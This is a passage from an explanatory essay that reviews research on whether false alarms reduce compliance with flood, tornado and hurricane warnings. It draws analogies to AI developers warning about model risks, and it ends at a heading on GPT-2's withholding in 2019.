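Memory jumps after a damaging flood and then halves every 25 years. In the standard version, trust rises by 0.1 after a hit and falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a miss. When a flood arrives with a warning, the model multiplies the damage by 0.2 raised to the power of preparedness, so a fully prepared community suffers 20% of the damage and an unprepared one suffers all of it.

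A community with a preparedness of 0.8 would suffer 28% of the damage. Three false alarms would lower its trust by 0.3 and its preparedness by 0.15, so it would then suffer 35%, ignoring any fading of memory. In one simulated history, a decade of false alarms reduced trust in this way. When a severe flood came twelve years later, it did more damage than in a version of the model without trust, even though the warning was accurate.

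Sawada and colleagues also set the cost of protective action to zero. When the model left out trust, the forecaster did best by warning at the slightest chance of a flood. When it included trust, the forecaster did better with a considerably higher threshold, because false alarms made later floods more damaging. They called this the "implicit cost" of a false alarm. It plays the same role as K in the threshold formula, but the simulation produces it, so nobody has to choose its value.

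The choice of threshold mattered most where high levees made floods rare. In those communities, memory of floods faded and preparedness depended more on trust in the forecaster, who had few chances to rebuild it. Communities with frequent floods remembered them well, and their forecasters had many chances to regain trust. A developer guarding against theft of model weights is closer to the rare-flood case.

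The flood model's trust rule is much harsher than Bayes' rule. If a source's alarms are true 40% of the time, like those of the discerning source in step 1, a Bayesian listener who sees enough of them will become almost certain that the source is discerning. In the flood model, where a hit cancels exactly one false alarm, trust in the same source falls by an average of 0.02 per warning and drifts towards zero. The Bayesian listener compares the record with what a good source could achieve, while the flood model's listener only counts right and wrong warnings. How dangerous a run of false alarms is depends heavily on which listener is closer to how people think.

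Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that data do not fully support their trust equation. They assumed a cry-wolf effect, so their simulation is not evidence that the effect exists. The best threshold rose when they made false alarms eight times as damaging to trust as misses, and fell when they reversed the ratio. In the simulation, losses often changed little when the threshold moved slightly away from its best value. If weather agencies already set their thresholds about right, comparing places with different false alarm ratios might therefore show only a weak effect on sheltering or damage, even if false alarms do reduce trust.

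### When listeners judge several sources as one

In all these models, each source has its own record. But a legislator who hears warnings from several AI companies may not remember which company gave which warning. Suppose three developers each give one false alarm. If the listener in step 1 judges them separately, trust in each falls to 72%. If the listener treats them as a single source with three false alarms, trust in each falls to 50%, as does trust in a fourth developer that has never given a warning. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.3, the listener would ignore that developer's first alarm.

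Some pooling is reasonable, because an error by one developer is evidence about the others if they use the same tests or hire from the same small group of experts. If a listener gave equal odds to the developers sharing one level of judgement and to their having nothing in common, the listener would trust the fourth developer at 64%. A correct warning by one developer would also raise trust in the rest.

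Some evidence suggests that people carry distrust over from one source to another. In Breznitz's experiments, a cancelled threat had more effect on a similar threat than on a different one. McCombs School of Business' *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust* describes 21 studies by Roberts, Levine and Risen with nearly 12,000 people, including ten online games in which paired participants exchanged cash. People who had a bad experience with one person became warier of the next person in a similar role, as when a customer who gets wrong information from one service agent distrusts the next.

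The results for institutions are more mixed. In *Is trust a zero-sum game?*, Dawson, Bista and Wilson ran three experiments with 2,951 people to test how they react when a news or information source makes a serious error about food regulations or COVID-19 precautions. Trust fell in the source that erred and did not rise in its competitors, and in several cases it fell in all the sources. This suggests that people often, but not always, judge sources separately, and that a rival with a clean record is unlikely to gain from another's mistake.

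The same problem can occur inside one organisation. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, ask whether drivers whose adaptive cruise control fails lose trust only in that feature or also in the car's other automated systems. They call the first component-specific trust and the second system-wide trust, and treat which one people use as an open question. An engineer who thinks one security rule is pointless could likewise keep respecting the others or conclude that the whole security department overreacts.

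Pooling also gives each developer a reason to warn too readily. In step 3, the compliance lost after a false alarm was valued at 2, and the best threshold was about 3%. If four developers share that loss equally, each loses only 0.5, and its own best threshold falls to (1 + 0.5) / (100 + 0.5), or about 1.5%. Each developer would then warn at about half the level of risk best for the four together, and they would all lose credibility faster than any of them intended.

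## Tornado warnings: do more false alarms mean less sheltering?

The threshold formula depends heavily on how much compliance falls after a false alarm, and every value for that fall so far has been a guess. Tornado warnings offer the best chance to measure it, because they are numerous and official archives record which ones were followed by a tornado. The National Weather Service issued 3,014 in 2025 (Graham, 2026). It aims for a false alarm ratio of no more than 71%. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service*, found that it met this target in nine of twelve years, probably in part because forecasters became more reluctant to warn after 2011. The ratio in recent years has therefore been closer to 70% than to the older figure of 74%. At 70%, about 2,100 of the warnings in 2025 would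 have been false.

Most people can comply easily by going to a basement or an inside room for a short time, but people in cars and mobile homes have to find shelter elsewhere. Under the cost-loss rule, someone with a basement has good reason to shelter even if seven warnings in ten are false. If false alarms still reduce sheltering, people must be reacting to the record of false alarms in a way the rule does not include.

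Trainor and colleagues report that earlier disaster research mostly found no cry-wolf effect. Serious dispute over whether tornado warnings produce one began when two economists studied casualties.

### Deaths and injuries

If false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, tornadoes should kill more people in places where more of the warnings have been false. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested this with American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They used regression to compare tornadoes while statistically holding other measured factors constant, including the strength of the tornado, how often tornadoes struck the area and how much advance warning people had.

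Tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between places). The effect appeared for every size of area and length of record used to calculate the ratio. The national ratio fell during those years, which by itself reduced deaths by an estimated 4% to 11%.

These are large effects if lost compliance explains them. Suppose that sheltering cuts a person's risk of death by 80% and that 60% of people shelter. The share who shelter would have to fall to about 52% for deaths to rise by 12%, and to about 41% for deaths to rise by 29%. A drop of 8 to 19 percentage points should be visible in a good survey of what people do.

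However, casualties are an indirect measure of behaviour, and something else about places with many false alarms might make tornadoes deadlier there. Bewley and colleagues found that local forecast offices differed substantially in their false alarms, misses and advance warning, even where tornadoes were about equally common. They could not identify the cause but thought that experience, training and staffing might contribute. An understaffed office might issue more false alarms and describe the danger less clearly. More people could then die in its area even if nobody had lost trust in its warnings. Simmons and Sutter adjusted for advance warning, but that deals with only part of this problem.

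Deaths are also concentrated in very few storms, so a handful of disasters can strongly affect an estimate based on deaths. Fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone, and a quarter of the deadly ones kill five or more people, according to the Weather Service's parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Injuries are more common, so the similar result for injuries is reassuring.

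Warnings have also changed since the study period. Until October 2007, the Weather Service warned whole counties, according to the Iowa Environmental Mesonet's *IEM Cow*, a public archive of warnings. It now warns a smaller area drawn around each storm. Under the old system, a tornado in one corner of a county made the warning a hit for the whole county, including people who had sheltered many miles away in calm weather. The official ratio may therefore have affected such people differently than it affects people today.

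Simmons and Sutter also compared the harm from false alarms with the benefit of longer advance warning, and found the two about equal. They concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms. In terms of the threshold formula, forecasters were already close to the best threshold. This conclusion holds only if the false alarm effect is real, because otherwise warning more readily would have saved lives.

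### What people believe about the warnings

Casualty records cannot reveal what people thought of the warnings. Trainor and colleagues conducted telephone interviews with 804 people in 17 counties, each within about a month of a tornado or tornado warning there, between 2008 and 2010. They asked people to describe a false alarm in their own words:

| Description of a false alarm | Share of people |
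|---|---|
| A reasonable warning of something that then did not happen | 41% |
| A warning given without good cause | 35% |
| Could not say | 9% |
| A siren test or a fault in the system | 7% |
| Nothing happened, with no further explanation | 6% |
| There is no such thing | 2% |

Among the people who defined a false alarm as a warning issued without good cause, some blamed a mistaken storm spotter, and one said of forecasters that "they lied to us". By this definition, a forecaster who always had good radar evidence would have raised no false alarms, even with an official false alarm ratio of 70%.

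People also underestimated how often false alarms occurred. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most areas. Most of the interviews followed storms that had produced a tornado, which may have led people to view the warnings more favorably.

The same gap appeared in quieter conditions. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,160 adults online in twelve south-eastern states in the summer of 2016. Respondents estimated the false alarm ratio at 39% on average, but the actual average in their counties was about 87%. People in counties with higher ratios did not give higher estimates. The correlation between estimated and actual ratios was about 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

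This is less surprising from a single household's point of view. A tornado damages a narrow strip of land, so nearly every warning a family receives is followed by no damage to its own home, even when the official record counts the warning as a hit. To learn the official ratio, the family would have to check after each warning whether a tornado had touched down elsewhere in the warned area. Many people probably judge a warning by the storm they saw, and may consider it correct if there was violent wind and hail.

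Ripberger and colleagues, by contrast, found that people's beliefs about warning accuracy did depend partly on the local record. Their September 2012 survey of 4,006 people also covered missed tornadoes. That may help explain the difference, since an unwarned tornado is much harder to overlook than a false alarm.

Ripberger and colleagues linked perceived errors to lower trust, but low trust could also lead people to perceive more errors. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local weather providers more reported fewer false alarms, even after accounting for the official false alarm ratio. Viewers who like the local forecaster may be more likely to remember a failed warning as a close call than as a blunder. Trainor and colleagues thought that trust and perceived false alarms probably influenced each other. A survey that questions each person once cannot separate the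 two effects, which matters because reducing false alarms will raise trust only if the errors lowered it.

People's estimates of the false alarm ratio also don't reliably predict what they do. In Trainor and colleagues' data, the estimates did not predict protective action. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, people who estimated a higher ratio were slightly *more* likely to have acted, perhaps because those who pay close attention to warnings both notice more false alarms and take more precautions. Lim and colleagues also cite a study of Nebraska undergraduates by Jauernic and van den Broeke (2017), in which higher estimates were associated with less sheltering.

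When Lim and colleagues asked people how a false alarm would affect them, 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions. But 44% said they would be more critical of it, and 55% said they would look for more information before deciding what to do. These shares total well over 100%, so many people must have agreed with more than one statement. They may still take warnings seriously but respond more slowly, like the resident of Carnation who would wait to check the dam siren. People also reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger.

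Lim and colleagues asked people who had not acted on a past warning for their reasons, and let them choose several. The most common reason, chosen by 1,341 people, was that the storm did not seem a threat. Previous experience had indicated to 868 people that they were not in danger, and 459 did not believe the alert was accurate. The answer about experience comes closest to a cry-wolf effect, though it could equally come from someone who had learned to recognise a harmless storm.

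### What people did

Both surveys also tested whether a county's official false alarm ratio predicted protective action. Trainor and colleagues found less action where the ratio was higher, but Lim and colleagues found no effect.

Their published coefficients are hard to compare because the units differ. Trainor and colleagues entered the ratio as a percentage, so their coefficient of −0.020 is the effect of one percentage point. Lim and colleagues entered it as a number from 0 to 1, so their coefficient of 0.566 is the effect of going all the way from 0% to 100%. Both coefficients describe changes in the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance that a person acts divided by the chance that the person does not. For a ten-point rise in the ratio, the odds are multiplied by:

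Trainor and colleagues: exp(−0.020 × 10) = 0.82

Lim and colleagues: exp(0.566 × 0.1) = 1.06

The table gives the results with approximate 95% ranges, calculated from the published standard errors. A value below 1 means less action.

| Survey and outcome | Change in odds for a ten-point rise in the false alarm ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues: any protective action | × 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.94 |
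| Trainor and colleagues: sheltering instead of doing nothing | × 0.61 | 0.48 to 0.77 |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 1 and 2: any physical action | × 1.06 | 0.97 to 1.15 |
| Lim and colleagues, surveys 3 and 4: any physical action | × 1.03 | 0.94 to 1.13 |

If 60% of people act at first, multiplying the odds by 0.82 reduces the share to 55%. The effect on sheltering is larger. Among people who either shelter or do nothing, the share who shelter would fall from 60% to 48%. A drop of about this size would be needed to explain the casualty figures. Other influences were also strong. For example, having no family emergency plan reduced the odds of acting about as much as a 39-point rise in the false alarm ratio would.

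Trainor and colleagues described their finding as the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between the false alarm ratio and protective behaviour, and urged "significant caution" in interpreting it. Only 11% of the people they tried to reach took part. They called only landlines, and their sample overrepresented women, white people and people over 65. The published fit statistics imply that the main regression used only about 370 of the 804 respondents, presumably because the others skipped at least one question.

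A more serious weakness is that everyone in a county has the same official ratio. The 17 counties gave only 17 values to compare, however many people answered the telephone, and the paper describes no correction for this. The true uncertainty is therefore probably greater than the ranges in the table show.

The 17 events also differed greatly. One was a tornado in Riley County, Kansas, in the second-highest category of strength, while the events in Denver and Tulsa were false alarms. People had more reason to shelter in Riley County, whatever they thought of past warnings, but the regression did not include storm strength. The county ratio also covered the year of the event, so a false alarm both raised a county's ratio and gave people less reason to act. This could produce a link between high ratios and inaction even if nobody remembered earlier warnings.

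Lim and colleagues studied far more counties and people. Judging from their fit statistics, one regression included about 1,330 people and the other about 1,190. The study's weakness is the narrow range of false alarm ratios in the Southeast. The average was about 88%, with a standard deviation of about 14 points, and roughly 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false.

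A narrow range makes an effect harder to detect, but one as large as Trainor and colleagues reported would still be hard to miss. Their figure of 0.82 is well below both of Lim and colleagues' ranges. Some of the differences between counties were surely due to chance, because the average respondent's county had only about 13 warnings in five years. If each warning has an 88% chance of being false, a county with five warnings has a 53% chance that all five are false, which gives a ratio of 100%. But even if chance had halved the estimated effect, 0.82 would have become about 0.90, still below both ranges.

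The narrow range could hide an effect that levels off. Suppose people lose patience as the ratio rises from 40% to 70% and then stop responding to further increases. A survey in the Southeast would find no effect, because it would compare counties with bad records to counties with worse ones. Lim and colleagues' results are good evidence that going from 80% to 95% makes little difference to whether people act, but weak evidence about what would happen if forecasters could bring the ratio down to 40%.

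Their regression may also have removed part of the effect they were testing for, because it controlled for how accurate people thought the alerts were. People who rated accuracy ten points higher had about 17% to 19% higher odds of acting. If false alarms discourage action by making warnings seem inaccurate, comparing only people with the same view of accuracy misses that part of the effect. Trainor and colleagues' regression has a similar problem, since it controlled for trust and the perceived frequency of false alarms, but they still found an effect.

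### Why the results differ

The three main results would be compatible if false alarms mostly affect sheltering rather than other responses. Lim and colleagues counted any physical response, such as going to a safe place or collecting supplies. Someone who used to go to the basement but now only gathers a torch and a radio would still count as having responded, but would be in more danger from a tornado. Trainor and colleagues' data fit this explanation. For each ten-point rise in the false-alarm ratio, the odds of sheltering, rather than only seeking information or protecting property, fell by about 20%. Casualties depend on sheltering, so Simmons and Sutter would have detected this change even if the share of people responding in some way had hardly changed.

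The years between the studies may matter too. Lim and colleagues point out that Trainor and colleagues collected their data before social media and wireless phone alerts were widely used. By 2016 people could look up a storm within seconds, so they may have relied less on the past record of warnings. Memory errors could also have made the later result less accurate, because Lim and colleagues asked about a past tornado without limiting how long ago it was, while Trainor and colleagues asked about an event in the previous few weeks.

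People cannot estimate the false-alarm ratio, so it is still strange that it would change what they do. They might learn from the record without knowing the number, much as drivers slow down at a bad junction without knowing its accident rate. They might also copy neighbours or local broadcasters who have become less alarmed. Or the ratio might have no effect, and the quality of the local forecast office and the kind of storms it faces might explain why the ratio is linked to casualties and inaction. Trainor and colleagues wrote that parts of "the causal puzzle" were missing.

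A modest effect on sheltering seems more likely than none, mainly because Simmons and Sutter used 19 years of national data and an outcome that does not depend on anyone's memory. Some summaries for practitioners are more confident than the evidence justifies. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) states that a high false alarm ratio has been shown to make warnings less effective at prompting action over time, but for tornadoes, at least, the largest survey of behaviour found otherwise. Lim and colleagues even advised forecasters who are undecided about a tornado warning to issue it.

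Better data would help, but Bewley and colleagues found in 2025 that the Weather Service had none on how the public responds to its warnings. Officials told them that measuring the direct effect was beyond the agency's staff and resources. NOAA has accepted a recommendation to assess how its communication affects what people do. The most useful study would follow the same households through several hits and false alarms, as Trainor and colleagues suggested. Comparing each household with itself would remove most of the differences between counties that complicate the existing work.

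### The effect of one more false alarm

All these studies compare whole records, but their coefficients allow a rough estimate of what a forecaster deciding whether to warn needs to know, which is the effect of one more false alarm. If nine of a county's twelve warnings were false (75%), another false alarm would make it ten out of thirteen (77%). If 60% of people took some protective action before, Trainor and colleagues' coefficient implies that 59% would do so afterwards. Their larger coefficient for sheltering implies a fall from 60% to 58% among people who either shelter or do nothing. Lim and colleagues' results imply no fall.

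One more false alarm seems to lower compliance with tornado warnings by between zero and two percentage points. The threshold calculation in the previous section used falls of one point and ten points, with very different results, and this evidence favours the smaller figure. A one-point fall would raise the best threshold for warning, but by much less than people who worry about crying wolf tend to assume.

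The drop in the share of people who act is small partly because one more false alarm barely changes the false-alarm ratio in a long record. A source with one correct warning and one false alarm has a ratio of 50%, and a second false alarm raises it to 67%. If Trainor and colleagues' coefficient held for such a short record, the share of people who act would drop from 60% to 52%. Nobody has tested whether the coefficient holds for short records. An AI developer that has restricted only one or two models has a record at least as short as this one.

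## Hurricane evacuations and laboratory tests: the effect when protection is costly

Sheltering from a tornado takes minutes, but evacuating for a hurricane can mean days away from home. The disaster researcher David Abramson calculated in 2008 that a week away cost the average Gulf Coast resident $500, or about $775 at today's prices, as Public Health Watch reported in 2026. By the cost-loss rule, a higher expense means that leaving makes sense only at a higher chance of harm, so a small loss of trust should lead more people to stay. If false alarms reduce compliance, the effect should appear sooner with evacuations than with tornado warnings.

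### Two evacuations in one summer

Hurricanes Bertha and Fran threatened South Carolina in July and September 1996. The governor ordered nearly the same evacuation each time, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. South Carolinians who had evacuated for Bertha had therefore experienced a false alarm only eight weeks before the order for Fran.

Less than two weeks after Fran, the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed 128 people in Hilton Head and 143 in Myrtle Beach at the entrances of grocery and discount stores. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reports that 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, the stronger storm, and that 76% had done the same thing both times. Since 24% changed their behaviour and the share leaving rose by 18 points, about 21% stayed for Bertha and left for Fran. Only about 3% left for Bertha and stayed for Fran, which gives a rough estimate of how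 many people behaved like the villagers in the fable.

People who stayed mostly thought that the storm was unlikely to hit them hard or that their home was safe. Dow and Cutter also asked whether people would leave for another hurricane. About a third said yes, 21% said no and 48% said it depended, mainly on the storm's strength and path. Only a few of those who said no mentioned storms that had missed, though one complained that "government leaders cried wolf too often". Of those who said no, 81% had stayed for both storms, so the expense of a wasted journey cannot be why they said no.

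Dow also concluded that officials had lost credibility. Only 6% to 8% of people named the governor's office as their most reliable source, compared with 15% to 18% for the Weather Channel. But nobody had asked these people the same question before Bertha, so officials may have had low credibility all along. Officials still influenced evacuations. When Baker (1997), in *Hurricanes Bertha and Fran in North and South Carolina*, asked South Carolinians why they had evacuated during Fran, 48% cited advice or orders from elected officials.

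Baker's telephone survey of 815 people is the better test of a cry-wolf effect because it covered both states. Bertha hit North Carolina but was a false alarm in South Carolina, so the effect should have made South Carolinians less willing to leave a second time.

| | South Carolina (Bertha missed) | North Carolina (Bertha struck) |
|---|---|---|
| Left for Fran, among people who left for Bertha | 89% | 91% |
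| Left for Fran, among people who stayed for Bertha | 29% | 28% |

The two-point gap in the first row could easily be due to chance. With roughly 126 evacuees in one state and 160 in the other, the true effect of the false alarm could range from a drop of about nine points to a rise of about five. Other differences between the states should have widened the gap, since North Carolinians had seen Bertha do damage and later forecasts showed Fran heading toward them. Fewer than 10% of those who did not evacuate for Fran gave an earlier unnecessary evacuation as a reason.

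Both surveys are good evidence that one expensive false alarm need not do much harm, but they cannot show the effect of several in a row. *Who Leaves and Who Stays* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016), which pooled 38 studies of real hurricanes and 11 of hypothetical ones, offers a little reassurance. It found that official warnings were among the consistent influences on evacuation, even though they cover far more coast than a storm ends up damaging.

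### Hurricane Rita and Hurricane Ike

The evacuation for Hurricane Rita in September 2005 was deadly. Hurricane Katrina had devastated the Gulf Coast a few weeks earlier, and when Rita headed for Galveston, Texas, more than 3.5 million people took to the roads in four days. Many lived well inland and had little need to leave, and their cars trapped people from the coast behind them. Drivers ran out of fuel and water in the heat, and a bus fire killed 24 nursing-home residents. Rita then turned and missed Galveston. Public Health Watch puts the deaths in the evacuation at 107, compared with six Texans killed by the storm itself.

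When Hurricane Ike approached the same coast three years later, about 40% of residents ignored mandatory evacuation orders despite warnings of "certain death", according to press reports cited by LeClerc (2014) in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. The link to Rita seemed obvious to many people. Just after the storm, Live Science's *Why People Ignore Hurricane Evacuation Warnings* (2008) listed memories of unnecessary evacuations among the reasons people stay.

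The 40% figure is weak evidence for that link because it has no baseline from before Rita. In Baker's survey, 30% of South Carolinians and 10% of North Carolinians who believed they were under a mandatory order for Fran also stayed. A fall in the total number of evacuees would not establish the link either. After Rita, planners around Houston and Galveston drew up evacuation zones so that coastal residents could leave first. If fewer people inland evacuated for Ike, the planners had partly intended that.

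Individual stories can mislead too. Liz Pouncy of Galveston left for Rita but stayed for Ike because she worked at the county jail and had to stay with the inmates. In a survey, her behavior would look just like a cry-wolf effect.

For *Should I Stay or Should I Go*, researchers interviewed pairs of Galveston neighbours after Ike, one who had left and one who had stayed. Those who stayed saw the storm as less of a threat than getting caught in traffic. They may well have learned from Rita that evacuating could be harder than they expected. This differs from the lesson in the fable, because they could have fully believed the forecast and still stayed. Chris Jones, who fled Rita with a grandfather on an oxygen tank, told Public Health Watch that sometimes "the evacuation is just as bad as the storm". Better roads and smaller evacuation zones would help someone like Jones more than a lower false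 alarm ratio would.

The claim that Rita reduced evacuation for Ike is therefore plausible but still anecdotal. A proper test would check whether people who had fled Rita were less likely to leave for Ike than neighbours who had stayed. Huang, Lindell and Prater did study household decisions before Katrina and Ike. According to Ryan, in *Evacuation*, they found that the best predictor of leaving was how badly people expected the storm to affect them personally.

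Rita may have had more effect on the officials who order evacuations. Jesse Ryholt, Galveston County's emergency management coordinator, said "it would really, really take a lot" to call a mass evacuation. Ryholt did not blame Rita for this, but officials who remember 107 deaths on the road have good reason to raise their warning threshold. A harmful false alarm could then lead to fewer precautions even if the public would still comply.

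Recent storms add little evidence about false alarms. Dunn, Ibarcena Woll and colleagues (2026), in *Hurricane Evacuation Decision Making in Pinellas County*, surveyed Floridians about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which struck within two weeks of each other in 2024. Helene was not a false alarm, since it flooded the county and killed twelve people there. In the evacuation zones, 85% of those who had stayed for Helene left for Milton, far above the 29% of South Carolinians who stayed for Bertha and then left for Fran. Some of that difference must be because people expected Milton to be much worse than Helene. The survey also shows that not everyone who refuses to leave distrusts the authorities. Of the people who stayed for Helene despite a mandatory order, about 60% said they trusted local authorities to guide their decisions.

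### When an escape looks like safety

Bertha was a close call for South Carolina, and people can draw opposite lessons from a close call. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) studied near misses, meaning close calls that ended well only by luck. They presented people with a threatened flood or hurricane and varied what each person knew about the past. People who knew of earlier near misses judged the danger to be lower and did less to protect themselves. Professional risk experts made the same mistake as the general public, according to Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*.

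People who repeatedly come through hurricanes without damage can become less likely to comply with warnings, even if they don't blame the source of those warnings. A homeowner who has come through three hurricanes unharmed, for example, may trust the forecaster completely and still think that hurricanes are not much of a threat to that house.

Dillon and colleagues regard the lower estimate of risk as an error. It is one if the chance of damage is known and constant, because past luck then does not change the risk from the next storm. A real homeowner may not know how exposed the house is, and would then learn a little from escaping damage three times.

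The same three researchers then studied how people interpret a near miss. According to their summary, quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people took more risks when they saw the event as a disaster that did not occur, but were more inclined to take precautions when they saw it as a disaster that *almost* happened. A storm that leaves a house untouched encourages the first interpretation, unless it also drops a tree on the car next door, which encourages the second.

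This may help explain why Bertha did so little harm to later compliance. South Carolina had some wind damage, and its residents could see what the storm had done in the next state. Another likely reason is that they had plenty of information about Fran. Someone in an experiment has only the few details the researchers supply, so a past escape stands out. Residents of Hilton Head could follow Fran's track on television for days, and most of the reasons they gave concerned Fran itself.

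People also react differently to false alarms when there was no danger. In January 2018 a state agency in Hawaii mistakenly sent out a ballistic missile alert by phone and took 38 minutes to correct it. Nautilus reported that in a later survey at least one person said he could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be better prepared next time. In Carnation, the town with the faulty dam siren, the director of the senior centre said the first false alarm had left it better prepared to evacuate.

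If a company caught an intruder one step away from its model weights, its managers could similarly conclude either that the security works or that it nearly failed.

### The road-salting experiment

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) used a laboratory experiment to control how many false alarms each person experienced, which surveys of real storms cannot do. Their analysis covered 354 psychology students who played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Each night, most saw a temperature forecast and a computer's advice on whether to salt the roads, while a control group saw only the forecast. Salting cost $1,000 in virtual money, and the penalty for not salting on a night that froze was $5,000. By the cost-loss rule, salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

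For some students the computer advised salting at a 10% chance of freezing, and for others at 20%, 30% or 40%. All of them had the same weather, with 18 freezing nights. LeClerc's dissertation gives the results in full, and the number of misses follows from its figures:

| Computer's threshold | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Misses | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
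|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The compliance score compares students' choices with those of the control group. A score of 1.00 means the advice had no influence, and a higher score means students made the advised choice more often than they would have without the advice.

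Students who received the most false alarms trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less and made worse decisions than students with the 20% threshold. LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate and described false alarms as a "subtle contributing factor" in people's failure to heed warnings, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015).

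Reducing false alarms below the level that made economic sense did not help. Among students who saw only a temperature and the advice, the 30% threshold did not produce significantly higher trust, compliance or decision quality than the 20% threshold. At 40%, the computer gave the fewest false alarms and students trusted it most on average, but its advice did not influence what they did. It had also missed 11 of the 18 freezes. People can evidently trust a source that gives few false alarms without finding its advice useful.

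Lowering the computer's threshold in this experiment changed its advice as well as the number of false alarms. With a 10% threshold, the computer recommended salting on nights with a 12% chance of freezing, when salting was not worth the money. Students who ignored it on those nights were right to, regardless of any earlier false alarms. Part of the drop in compliance may therefore be a response to bad advice rather than to earlier false alarms, which weakens the experiment as a test of the cry-wolf effect.

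About half the students who received advice also saw the probability of freezing. With the 20% threshold, seeing it raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and improved decisions. Trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83, though that difference could be due to chance. Showing the probability helped more than reducing false alarms did, but it can backfire when the probability is low. In earlier versions of the task, salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was about 17% or higher, yet at chances of 17% to 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature. Anyone warning of an unlikely catastrophe has the same problem, because people can take "5%" to mean that they don't need to act.

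In those earlier versions, students followed the computer's advice for an average of only three nights before departing from it. Explaining how the computer worked and why following its advice would benefit them in the long run made no meaningful difference.

### Bidding for protection

A cleaner design gives people different warning histories and then the same final warning. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) used this design online with 2,000 people in the United Kingdom. In each of ten seasons, participants held 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all if the season was extreme and they had no protection. They saw the forecast probability of an extreme season, with a warning if it was 60% or more, and stated the most they would pay for full protection. The computer later picked one season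 to count and set a random price, and participants bought protection at that price if they had bid at least that much. They therefore could not gain by bidding more or less than protection was worth to them.

One group received accurate forecasts, a second received forecasts that often exaggerated the danger (such as 60% when the true risk was 15%), and a third received forecasts that often understated it. In the first nine seasons, about 25% of warnings were false in the accurate group and 58% in the group with exaggerated forecasts. Everyone received an accurate tenth forecast.

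| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Average bid after a warning | Average bid with no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Many false alarms | 305 | 170 |
| Many misses | 349 | 202 |

The false alarms reduced bids after a warning by 25 points, or about 8%. This is a cry-wolf effect, since the last forecast was equally good in all three groups, but it is small. For someone who bids exactly the expected loss, lowering the forecast probability by five percentage points would have the same effect. If people had ignored the stated probabilities and gone only by how many past warnings had come true, they would have bid about 373 points in the accurate group and 211 in the false alarm group, a gap of about 160 points.

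The effect lasted, as false alarms in the first three seasons reduced the final bid about as much as those in the three most recent ones. But participants still bid more when the stated probability was higher, and those with many false alarms responded to that probability as strongly as those with accurate forecasts. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues concluded that stating the probability may matter more than the long-run rate of errors.

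Misses raised bids whether or not there was a warning, apparently because participants who had suffered unannounced bad seasons decided that the forecasts were too optimistic. In Ripberger and colleagues' tornado survey, by contrast, misses were associated with less willingness to act. People may therefore be more receptive to the next warning from a source that has understated a danger, though perhaps only if they can see which way it tends to err.

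Participants had only £5 at stake and all saw probabilities, so false alarms could matter more where people have more to lose and aren't given probabilities. Even so, their source systematically exaggerated, as the boy in the fable did, and they kept most of their willingness to pay.

### Cost, frequency or interpretation

Of the three, frequency has the best evidence, but its effect is small. More than doubling the share of false warnings cut bids by 8%, and the road-salting students reacted mainly to a computer that advised salting when it was not worth the cost.

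None of these studies varied the burden of protection while keeping the false alarms the same, so the idea that false alarms reduce compliance sooner when protection is burdensome has not been tested directly. But the surveys after Bertha and Fran count against it. Leaving home is far more trouble than going down to a basement, yet about nine in ten of those who left for Bertha left again for Fran. When protection is burdensome, people may examine each new threat more carefully and rely less on the source's record. The burden clearly affects how many people comply in the first place. It could also reduce later compliance if a precaution turns out to be much more painful than people expected, which is the most believable explanation for Rita's effect.

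How people interpret a near miss probably matters most, because it can change the direction of the effect as well as its size. The same near miss can make people more careless if they think they were safe, or more careful if they think they were lucky. The evidence comes largely from hypothetical storms, so it deserves only moderate confidence. People on a coast can look at the storm's track and the damage in the next state before they decide. When a developer withholds an AI model and nothing happens, outsiders have no similar evidence and must rely much more on what the developer and its critics tell them.

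## GPT-2 in 2019: a withheld model and a harm that did not appear

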